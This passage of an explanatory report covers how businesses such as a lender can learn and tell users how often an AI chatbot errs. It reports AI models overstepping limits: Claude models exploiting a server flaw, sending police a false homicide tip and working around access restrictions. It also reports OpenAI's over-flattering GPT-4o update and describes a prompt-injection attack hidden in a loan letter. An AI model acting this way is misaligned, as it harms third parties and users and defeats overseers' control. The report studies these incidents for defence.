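"In November 2026 we tested the chatbot on 1,000 customer questions. It gave wrong answers to 27 of the 90 questions about early-repayment fees, and in 19 of those it said there was no fee when there was one. It got 33 of the other 910 wrong. If a customer quotes a fee from the chatbot, look it up in the fee schedule before you confirm it."

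The medical evidence may not fully apply here, because patients overestimated the risk from words like "common", whereas some of the lender's customers might underestimate it. In both cases, a number is less open to interpretation.

Both messages also tell people what to do, which general warnings often don't. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the disclaimer in the title with a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example conversation. Among 500 American adults, the cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about risks specific to health lowered it more than cards about general risks. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. The cards described kinds of risk, not how often the model fails on particular questions,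 so the experiment does not show whether the lender's more specific sentence would do better.

Customers may need to be told about fee errors in particular. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who used a speech translator quickly learned to be wary of incomplete or unnatural translations, but found it hardest to learn that some topics led to more errors. A wrong fee in a well-written answer is an error of this topic-related kind, so customers are unlikely to learn about it from experience alone.

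### When a warning is not enough

Sometimes the errors form no clear pattern. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model that suggested repairs for claims. The researchers inspected the 81 low-scoring cases out of 1,500 test cases. In many of them, the model had suggested the right repair in different words. The real errors were a mixture of omitted repairs, wrong actions and wrong parts, and no type dominated. If the lender's errors were similarly mixed, it could honestly report only the overall error rate, and it would need people to check any answer with serious consequences.

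Software may be able to detect errors that people cannot anticipate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's internal activity, before it writes anything, carries information about whether its answer will be right. The questions that are hard for a model by this measure differ systematically from those that people judge hard. Customers could not be taught to recognise these questions, but software could send the questions to a stronger model or a member of staff. The lender would need the developer's help, because it has no access to the model's internals.

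An updated model can also get a question wrong that the old one got right, even when its average score improves, which researchers call a negative flip. When Chen, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on a reading test, the overall scores differed by only 0.7 percentage points, but the newer model scored 41.2 points lower on calculations with large numbers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that reliably identifies negative flips in advance.

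Suppose an update corrects 40 of the lender's 60 errors, including all 27 about early repayment, and introduces 15 new ones about late-payment charges. Accuracy rises from 94% to 96.5%. But the warning about early repayment is now false, and staff have no reason to doubt what the chatbot says about late payments. So the lender has to repeat the whole test after each update, not just the questions that failed last time. Dating each warning helps staff spot old ones.

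Finally, the lender may find more patterns than anyone can remember. If a call costs £5 and a mistake costs £300, even late-payment charges would qualify for a warning, and customers would probably skip a list of five warnings. The lender can rank the patterns by how much money customers could lose each month, and show each warning only when somebody asks about that subject. A customer who asks about Saturday opening hours then sees nothing about fees. Staff deal with every subject, so they need a list, but it can be short. Three patterns, each with the right place to look it up, would fit on a card beside the screen.

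## What developers should tell the businesses that build on their models

The lender can repeat its tests after an update only if it knows about the update, and usually only the developer can tell it. The developer also knows what data went into the model and how it behaved in months of testing. Most large developers publish a good deal of this, but they write much of it for safety researchers and regulators. A business that wants the model to help read bank statements has to search hard for anything it can use.

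### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers describe each model in a standard document of one or two pages, called a model card. The card would list the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, training data and test results, with separate results for different groups of people. One sample card covered a model that detects smiles in photographs. The results showed that it often classified older men as smiling when they were not, so a business planning to use it on photographs of older people could see the problem from the card.

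The format suits a model that does one task. A smile detector can make only two kinds of error: reporting a smile that isn't there or missing a real one. A foundation model can fail in many more ways, and developers have largely turned to system cards, which OpenAI published for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. These cover tests of a model together with its safeguards, and focus on serious harm.

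They are also much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to about 120 pages. It covers safety tests before release, breaches of the company's usage policy, "reward hacking" (passing a test by a shortcut instead of doing the task), the models' safety as agents, signs that they pursue goals nobody intended, and their possible welfare. Both models are well over a year old, so the lender would need the card for the model it uses now.

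A lender could still learn from a card like this about prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions in a web page or an email take control of a model. Anthropic tested about 600 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of attacks without extra safeguards and 89% with them. A loan applicant could try the same attack by adding "Recommend approval" in white text to her covering letter. The lender would learn that the attack is realistic and that about one attempt in nine got past Anthropic's own safeguards, but not whether those safeguards protect a summariser that the lender built itself.

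The card's main subjects don't include how often the models leave a debt out of a summary or confuse two people on a joint account, so a lender could read all 120 pages without learning whether to trust the models to handle a bank statement.

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, which may differ from what they do, but it can help a business tell a fault from a design choice. If the chatbot tells a customer that there is no fee because she seems to want to hear that, the lender can point out that honesty is one of the five values. In the same revision, OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, and broad values are harder to check an answer against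 than specific rules.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern what happens after its release. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, but developers have since replaced most of the models it covers. Those models include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

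The average had been 58 in 2024. The nine companies that appear in both editions fell only from an average of about 55 to about 49, although Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. The other 11 points of the fall came from changes in which companies were scored. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, and several companies from 2024 dropped out.

Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they added new subjects and raised the standard for several old ones, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. Also, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before, and the researchers had to gather the facts themselves for six of the 13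 companies. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they use the reports to publish some information for the first time.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, and Google was so late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the company, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports.

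Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects society. A lender can do without most of this information. It has more reason to worry that, as Wan and colleagues found, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model. A model trained on the test questions may score well on them and do badly on a new file.

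The total score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a supplier. A developer earns points for reporting its water use and its organisation chart, neither of which affects a loan. Anthropic outscored OpenAI and met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, but one of those two was the policy on keeping and deleting data, which a lender handling bank statements would want to read first. A developer that lets anyone download its model's parameters may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release parameters, and their average score was 30.

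Wan and colleagues also found that companies selling mainly to businesses were more transparent. These include the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Customer pressure may be part of the reason, since Smith and Luka note that corporate buyers examine suppliers' documents on model behaviour, data handling and known limitations before signing a contract. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored close to the average, so these four companies are not much evidence that customer pressure makes developers more transparent.

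### The EU's documentation form

Developers that follow the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice fill in a standard form, which covers the information they must give to regulators and, under Article 53, to firms that build on their models. Each field shows who may see it. The table lists the main fields.

| Subject | Firms that build on the model can see | Only regulators can see |
|---|---|---|
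| Identity | Names of the developer and model, release dates | Evidence that a copy of the model is genuine |
| Properties | Outline of the architecture, types and maximum size of input and output | Detailed design choices and the reasons for them |
| Use | Intended uses, acceptable-use policy, licence, systems the model suits, how to connect to it | |
| Training data | Types of data and broad categories of source | How the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and checked it for bias |
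| Training process | | Main steps and decisions, computing power, energy use |

To see their part, regulators must explain why they need it.

The form would help the lender rule out a model that cannot accept a 60-page application or whose licence forbids credit decisions. But the part of the form that the lender can see, like the list in Annex XII, does not include error rates.

Developers that have signed the code also make a more useful promise: to answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, when a firm needs further information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. They also agree to publish contact details for such requests. The lender should check whether its supplier has signed, because not every large developer has (Meta refused in 2025).

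### Questions for the supplier

If the lender asks only for "documentation", it will probably get a link to a system card. Specific questions will work better. The answers below are invented, but a supplier could give similar ones without revealing how it built the model.

| What the lender should ask | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which uses did you test the model for, and which do you advise against? | "We tested summaries of documents up to 50 pages long. Do not rely on the model to add up figures." |
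| How often does it make mistakes on tasks like ours? | "It misread at least one figure in 3% of 2,000 scanned invoices. We have not tested bank statements." |
| What got worse in this version? | "It reads tables better, but it is more likely to guess when a page is unclear." |
| What do you do with our data? | "We keep requests for 30 days to detect abuse and do not train on them. Two contractors, named in the contract, can see them." |
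| How will you tell us about updates, and can we keep the old version? | "By email, 60 days ahead. You can use the current version until 1 June." |
| Whom do we tell about a failure, and what happens next? | "Write to this address. An engineer will reply within two working days, and we will warn other customers if the fault affects them." |

The wording matters most in the third question, which should ask what got worse. Asking "What changed?" will produce a list of improvements, which developers announce anyway. If the developer admits that one kind of answer got worse, the lender knows where to look first.

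For the second question, the lender should also ask how many documents the supplier tested, what kind they were, which version of the model it used and what it counted as an error. An error rate means little without these details. For example, "97% accurate" could mean that the model read 97% of the figures correctly. If each statement has 40 figures and the errors fall at random, about 70% of statements would then contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.97⁴⁰).

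A large developer may not answer a small lender's questions, but it may already have published some of the answers, for example in a change log, a data policy or a schedule for retiring old versions. An employee of the lender can fill in the table from public documents in a day, send the developer a short list of what is missing, and do the same for a second developer. If neither answers a question, the lender will have to find the answer by testing.

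A lender that buys a finished chatbot from a vendor should put these questions to the vendor. It should also ask what instructions the vendor has added to the model, because the vendor can change the chatbot's behaviour without changing the underlying model.

### What only the lender can test

Suppose the supplier's 3% figure is honest and comes from a good test. The lender runs 200 of its own scanned bank statements through the model and finds a misread number in 14 of them, or 7%. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 4% and 11%, so the lender's documents are almost certainly harder to read than the supplier's invoices. Perhaps applicants photograph their statements on a kitchen table, which the supplier could not have known.

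The developer also cannot know what the lender's customers mean by "settling up", which fees the lender changed in September, or which instructions the lender gave the chatbot. Unless the lender sends it the files, it cannot tell whether the summariser makes more mistakes for applicants whose statements come from foreign banks. The lender must test for all of these itself. It must also watch loan officers at work, because a model that is right 93% of the time may be safe only if staff open the original file.

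The supplier's answers still save work. If the supplier reports that the model guesses when a page is unclear, the lender can include plenty of blurred pages among its 200 files.

Testing also gives the lender some protection against unannounced updates. The lender could ask the chatbot the same 50 questions every Monday. If the chatbot usually gets two or three wrong and one week gets nine wrong, something has probably changed, and staff can take over fee questions while someone finds out what. The test will miss faults in answering kinds of questions it doesn't include, as OpenAI discovered in 2025.

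### OpenAI's over-flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

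The second account is a good model for other developers because it explains how the mistake reached users. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal weakened others that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway, which it called the wrong decision.

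OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes were not detailed enough. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, along with any known limitations.

A lender's chatbot could have the same fault. Most of the lender's test questions are neutral, such as "Is there a fee for early repayment?" An over-agreeable model may answer this correctly and still answer wrongly when a customer writes, "I'm repaying in March, and there's no fee, right?" Once the lender knows about the fault, it can add 20 questions that each contain a false assumption to its Monday test. It would not have known to do this from a release note that mentioned only "improvements to personality."

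Many businesses can avoid such surprises by choosing a dated version of a model, which the developer leaves unchanged until retiring it. Businesses that always use the newest version get updates as soon as ChatGPT's users do, or soon after.

### Anthropic's report of unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool.

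On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip through a form on a police site about unsolved murders. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in to sites, open accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

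Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. By then 81 days had passed, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", pointing out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

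Anthropic had already learned that a quick report can be incomplete. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of test runs, using an AI agent to save time. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. The search had missed a set of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident while preparing material for METR, a research group that tests AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

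So speed and completeness do conflict, but that is a weak defence of the delay in Philadelphia, because a company can telephone the police about one false tip before it has searched for others. Detecting incidents is the harder problem, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. OpenAI was much faster in 2025, but its mistake was easier to detect because millions of people could see it.

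Anthropic addressed its report to the public and notified the government agencies involved. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents generally apply to much more serious events, and would not have required Anthropic to tell a lender anything. But the report contains two warnings for any business whose agent can use the web. First, a list of forbidden actions will have gaps, so the lender should list what its agent may do and block everything else. Second, Anthropic found that in most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. If the lender's agent cannot open an applicant's credit file, it may look for another way in, so the lender should check that it stops and asks a loan officer.

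Few businesses would find these points unless someone there reads AI safety reports. A developer could send its business customers a short notice instead, and follow up when it knows more. After a fault that affected the summariser, the notice might read:

"Between 12 and 15 October, our model sometimes dropped minus signs when it read tables. If you used it on bank statements on those dates, check the balances. We have gone back to the previous version. We do not yet know the cause and will write again by 22 October."

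The lender could act on this the same morning by pulling the applications from those four days and checking for overdrafts that the summaries had wrongly described as savings.

### Developers' reasons for withholding information

Security is often a good reason to leave out details. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A developer should not publish the exact wording that makes its model follow hidden instructions. The lender can do without that wording, but it needs to know that applicants can hide instructions in a document, and that removing invisible text before the model reads the file will stop some of these instructions.

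Developers could give more detail to customers who promise to keep it secret. This may work when the customer is a bank that negotiates its contract, but it works less well when anyone with a credit card can sign up, because attackers can sign up too.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold training data and methods than to withhold answers to the lender's six questions. IBM released enough information for outside researchers to reproduce its training data, but it may have had less to lose from disclosure than companies with more capable models.

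Developers are partly to blame for the length of their documents. A 120-page system card is useful to a researcher, but a lender with one IT manager will not read it, and customers hardly ever open such documents. Cutting the card would make it less useful to researchers, so a better solution is to add two pages, in the style of the 2019 model cards, that thousands of businesses could use. These pages would give error rates for common business tasks such as summarising a document, copying figures from a table and answering questions from a price list.

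Developers also have reason to stay silent because a weakness they publish could be used in a lawsuit or a rival's sales pitch. If one supplier admits to an error rate of 3% and another gives no figure, a careless buyer may prefer the second. The lender can avoid this mistake by running the same 200 bank statements through both models before it chooses.

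## Helping users judge a single answer

The lender's tests produce error rates, but a customer sees one answer at a time. Suppose she asks whether she can repay her loan early, and the chatbot says she can, with no fee. Knowing that the chatbot is right 94% of the time doesn't tell her whether this reply is among the other 6%. The lender can accompany the reply with a general warning, a statement of confidence, supporting reasons, sources, or an offer to pass the question to staff. These help only if they lead her to trust right answers more than wrong ones. A warning that makes her doubt every answer equally doesn't help, nor does an explanation that makes every answer more convincing.

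### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but its prose usually doesn't reveal them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. The model gives answer C a probability of 0.46 and then writes an explanation of why C is correct. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95.

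The paper distinguishes two gaps between readers and models. The calibration gap is how much worse readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To measure calibration, the researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |average confidence − share correct|,

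where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. If a reader gives ten answers a 90% chance and six are right, that group is off by 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 94% of the lender's chatbot's answers are correct, someone who gives every answer a 94% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to check.

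In the experiments, 301 Americans each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The table compares the models' confidence with that of people who read an ordinary explanation and people who read one worded to match the model's confidence.

| Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched wording |
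|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o (small) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o (small) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers. The small GPT-4o model has almost no calibration gap but the widest discrimination gap of the three.

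A second experiment varied the length from a bare statement of the answer, about nine words, to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement). Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people took length as a sign of quality. They also suggest that training may encourage overconfident prose, because the people who rate models' answers tend to prefer detailed ones.

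In a simulation, matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. The explanations in the second experiment opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a probability of up to 0.65, and "sure" matched one above 0.75. The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which somewhat overstates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

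Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers, but when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, it did not make their choices more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The lender's customer is in a better position, because staff can look up the fee.

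### How well current models state their confidence

GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o are obsolete. Businesses often cannot see the internal probabilities of commercial models, so recent studies mostly ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

Models' stated confidence is still too high on average, especially on hard tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. When the models guessed the age at which a person would die, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being within a year of the correct age, but under 10% of their guesses were. They gave themselves an 81% chance of being within 20 years, and 92% of their guesses were. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

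In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as a human volunteer on a score that combines accuracy with calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the chance of being right. But five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always reports a 25% chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest, so the lender cannot assume that a recent model is well calibrated.

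Even a single model can be well calibrated on one task and badly on another. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to spot AI-generated portraits, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On questions about a folder of financial documents, it stated about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, as Sánchez (2026) found in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. The Ultra version picked out 100 open problems in geometry that it expected to have at least an even chance of settling. It put its average chance at 62% and succeeded with 10%, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

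Of these, the financial documents are most like the lender's loan files. Sánchez used only 41 questions. The grading software also rejected some right answers because of their format, so the model may be less overconfident than it appeared. On the same questions, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when given only the relevant documents and slightly overconfident when it had to search the whole folder.

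Models also use the confidence scale differently. In tests on satellite images, *EarthRecord* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash stated at least 90% confidence in 89% of its runs and was right in 85% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 stated that much confidence in only 2% of its runs and was right in all of those. Discrimination ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 across the models tested. If the lender switches models, "90% sure" may mean something quite different.

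The lender should therefore not show customers the model's stated confidence. It can have the model state a confidence for each of its 1,000 test questions and record how often answers at each level were right. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 80% of the time, the accurate figure is 80%. Showing that figure still has a drawback, because users may trust a precise number too much, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns.

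Developers can train a model to state its confidence more reliably. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, put each training question to a model many times and trained it to state more confidence when its answers agreed. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1 mini's discrimination, or how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The gains were smaller in subjects outside the training, such as law and medicine, so training on general knowledge may not carry over fully to a lender's questions about repayment terms.

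### Passing doubtful answers to a person

Confidence can be useful even if customers never see it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to ask for human review. Suppose the lender's 1,000 test answers divide like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 850 | 12 | 1.4% |
| Low | 150 | 48 | 32% |

This corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.85, the best figure in *EarthRecord*. If the lender passes every low-confidence question to staff, and staff get them right, customers receive 12 wrong answers per 1,000 questions instead of 60. With 20,000 questions a month, staff would answer 3,000, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

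If the lender cannot afford this, it can hand over only the low-confidence questions where a mistake would be expensive. Or it can ignore confidence and hand over questions by subject, starting with early-repayment fees. Choosing by subject would be the only option with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, because there would be no low-confidence group to hand over. It gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence when Sánchez supplied only the relevant documents.

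Handing a question over to staff protects customers who would ignore a warning, because they never see the chatbot's doubtful answer. But it also makes them wait, and outside working hours there may be nobody to take the question. If so, the chatbot should tell customers when staff will reply and not guess in the meantime.

### Reasons and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked. These are arguments for the answer and may not reflect how the model arrived at it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reasons or links to sources help people.

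In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious assistant, which was right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The assistant gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy when the assistant was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

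| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so when the assistant gave only an answer, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Customers may be less easily misled on everyday questions, such as a business's Saturday opening hours.

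Which format works best depends on how often the chatbot is right. If these percentages held for the lender's customers and the chatbot were right 94% of the time, customers would reach the correct conclusion more often with an explanation alone than with sources alone (about 75% compared with 71%), because they would reject fewer correct answers. Giving both would do best, at about 76%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal. For early-repayment fees, where believing a wrong answer can cost £300 and doubting a correct one leads to a phone call, the lender should give most weight to the column for wrong answers, where sources alone did best.

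Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and that links were clicked in only 318 of the 1,232 cases where they were available (26%). When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked still answered incorrectly most of the time, but they were correct more often than those who did not click (37% versus 24%). The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links.

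The links in the experiment led to real and relevant pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do. Sánchez argues that "a citation is not a receipt", using "citation" for a pointer that the model supplies and "receipt" for one that somebody else can follow and check. A receipt also has to lead to a document that the reader can open, so a reference to the lender's internal fee database would be no use to a customer.

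In the Air Canada case, Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer even though it linked to the correct policy. The lender would do better to quote the relevant clause beside the answer, so customers can compare the two without clicking.

Such a comparison helps because people notice contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. With only three cases, differences between the questions might account for some of the gap. If developers train models to write more consistent explanations without also making the answers more accurate,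 they could remove a useful clue.

Asking a chatbot to reconsider may not help much. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell.

Loan officers need sources in a different form. The summariser can put a page number beside each figure, as in "Existing loan: £4,200 (bank statement, page 3)", so that the officer can check it in seconds. The officer can then catch invented and misread figures, but not a debt that the summary leaves out, because an omitted debt has no page number. To help with omissions, the system could list the pages it drew nothing from, and the officer could look through those.

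### Notices that never change

ChatGPT carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and other chatbots have similar ones. These notices are easy to add, but they are the same for every answer, so at best they make people check more often, without showing them which answers to check.

Warning labels may do little to help users judge a chatbot's answer. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stayed above the conversation throughout. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A banner warning that the chatbot may agree with people even when they are wrong slightly lowered participants' trust in it, but they remained just as sure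 that they were in the right and were no more willing to apologise.

Flattery may be harder to resist than a misstated fee, because people want to believe it. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether notices about mistakes are equally weak. Still, their result is a reason not to judge a notice by whether customers say it made them more cautious.

Moving the notice or making it bolder may not help. In a very small study of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant difference between positions, and some participants took the notice as a sign that the AI was honest. Any effect may also wear off as people get used to the notice, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests could happen with fixed disclaimers.

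Models can also write disclaimers into their answers, most often in medicine. Sharma and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) that the share of language models' medical answers that included a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, by contrast, found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of answers. At least part of the difference arises because the second figure also counts advice to see a doctor. A model that drops "I am not a doctor" but adds "go to hospital today if the pain spreads" has probably become more helpful.

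It matters more whether disclaimers appear beside the dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a disclaimer to every answer to a written question but to none of their answers about images. Patients therefore could not rely on a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer was safe.

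### The objection to constant hedging

A chatbot that attaches a warning to every answer is not much use. If customers heeded the warnings and called the lender about all 20,000 of the month's answers, they would spend £100,000 worth of time, at £5 per call, whereas the chatbot's mistakes about early repayment cost them about £11,400 a month. More likely, customers would soon ignore the warnings, including the one about fees.

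This objection applies to giving the same warning with every answer. If the lender attached its warning only to the 1,800 answers a month about early-repayment fees, checking them all would cost customers £9,000, which is less than the mistakes cost them. Customers could also learn something from the lack of a warning on other subjects, provided the lender had tested its answers on those subjects.

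Training makes it hard for models to vary their confidence in this way. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that most tests score answers only as right or wrong. A guess with a 20% chance of success then scores 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to reward guessing. But models taught to say "I don't know" may withhold answers they could have given correctly. Hu and colleagues want developers to make calibration a main target of training and testing, which would penalise both needless doubt and false certainty. Until that happens, the lender will often do better to base its warnings on its own error rates than on how sure the model sounds.

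### Three versions of one answer

Suppose that in December 2026 a customer asks a lender's chatbot whether she can repay her loan in January without a fee. The chatbot's answer is yes, which is wrong. The lender could present that answer in any of these ways.

**With a general warning:** "Yes, you can repay your loan in January without a fee. AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

An answer with a statement of confidence might read: "I think you can repay your loan in January without a fee, but I'm not sure. About 30 in 100 of my answers about early-repayment fees are wrong. I suggest asking our staff to confirm before you repay."

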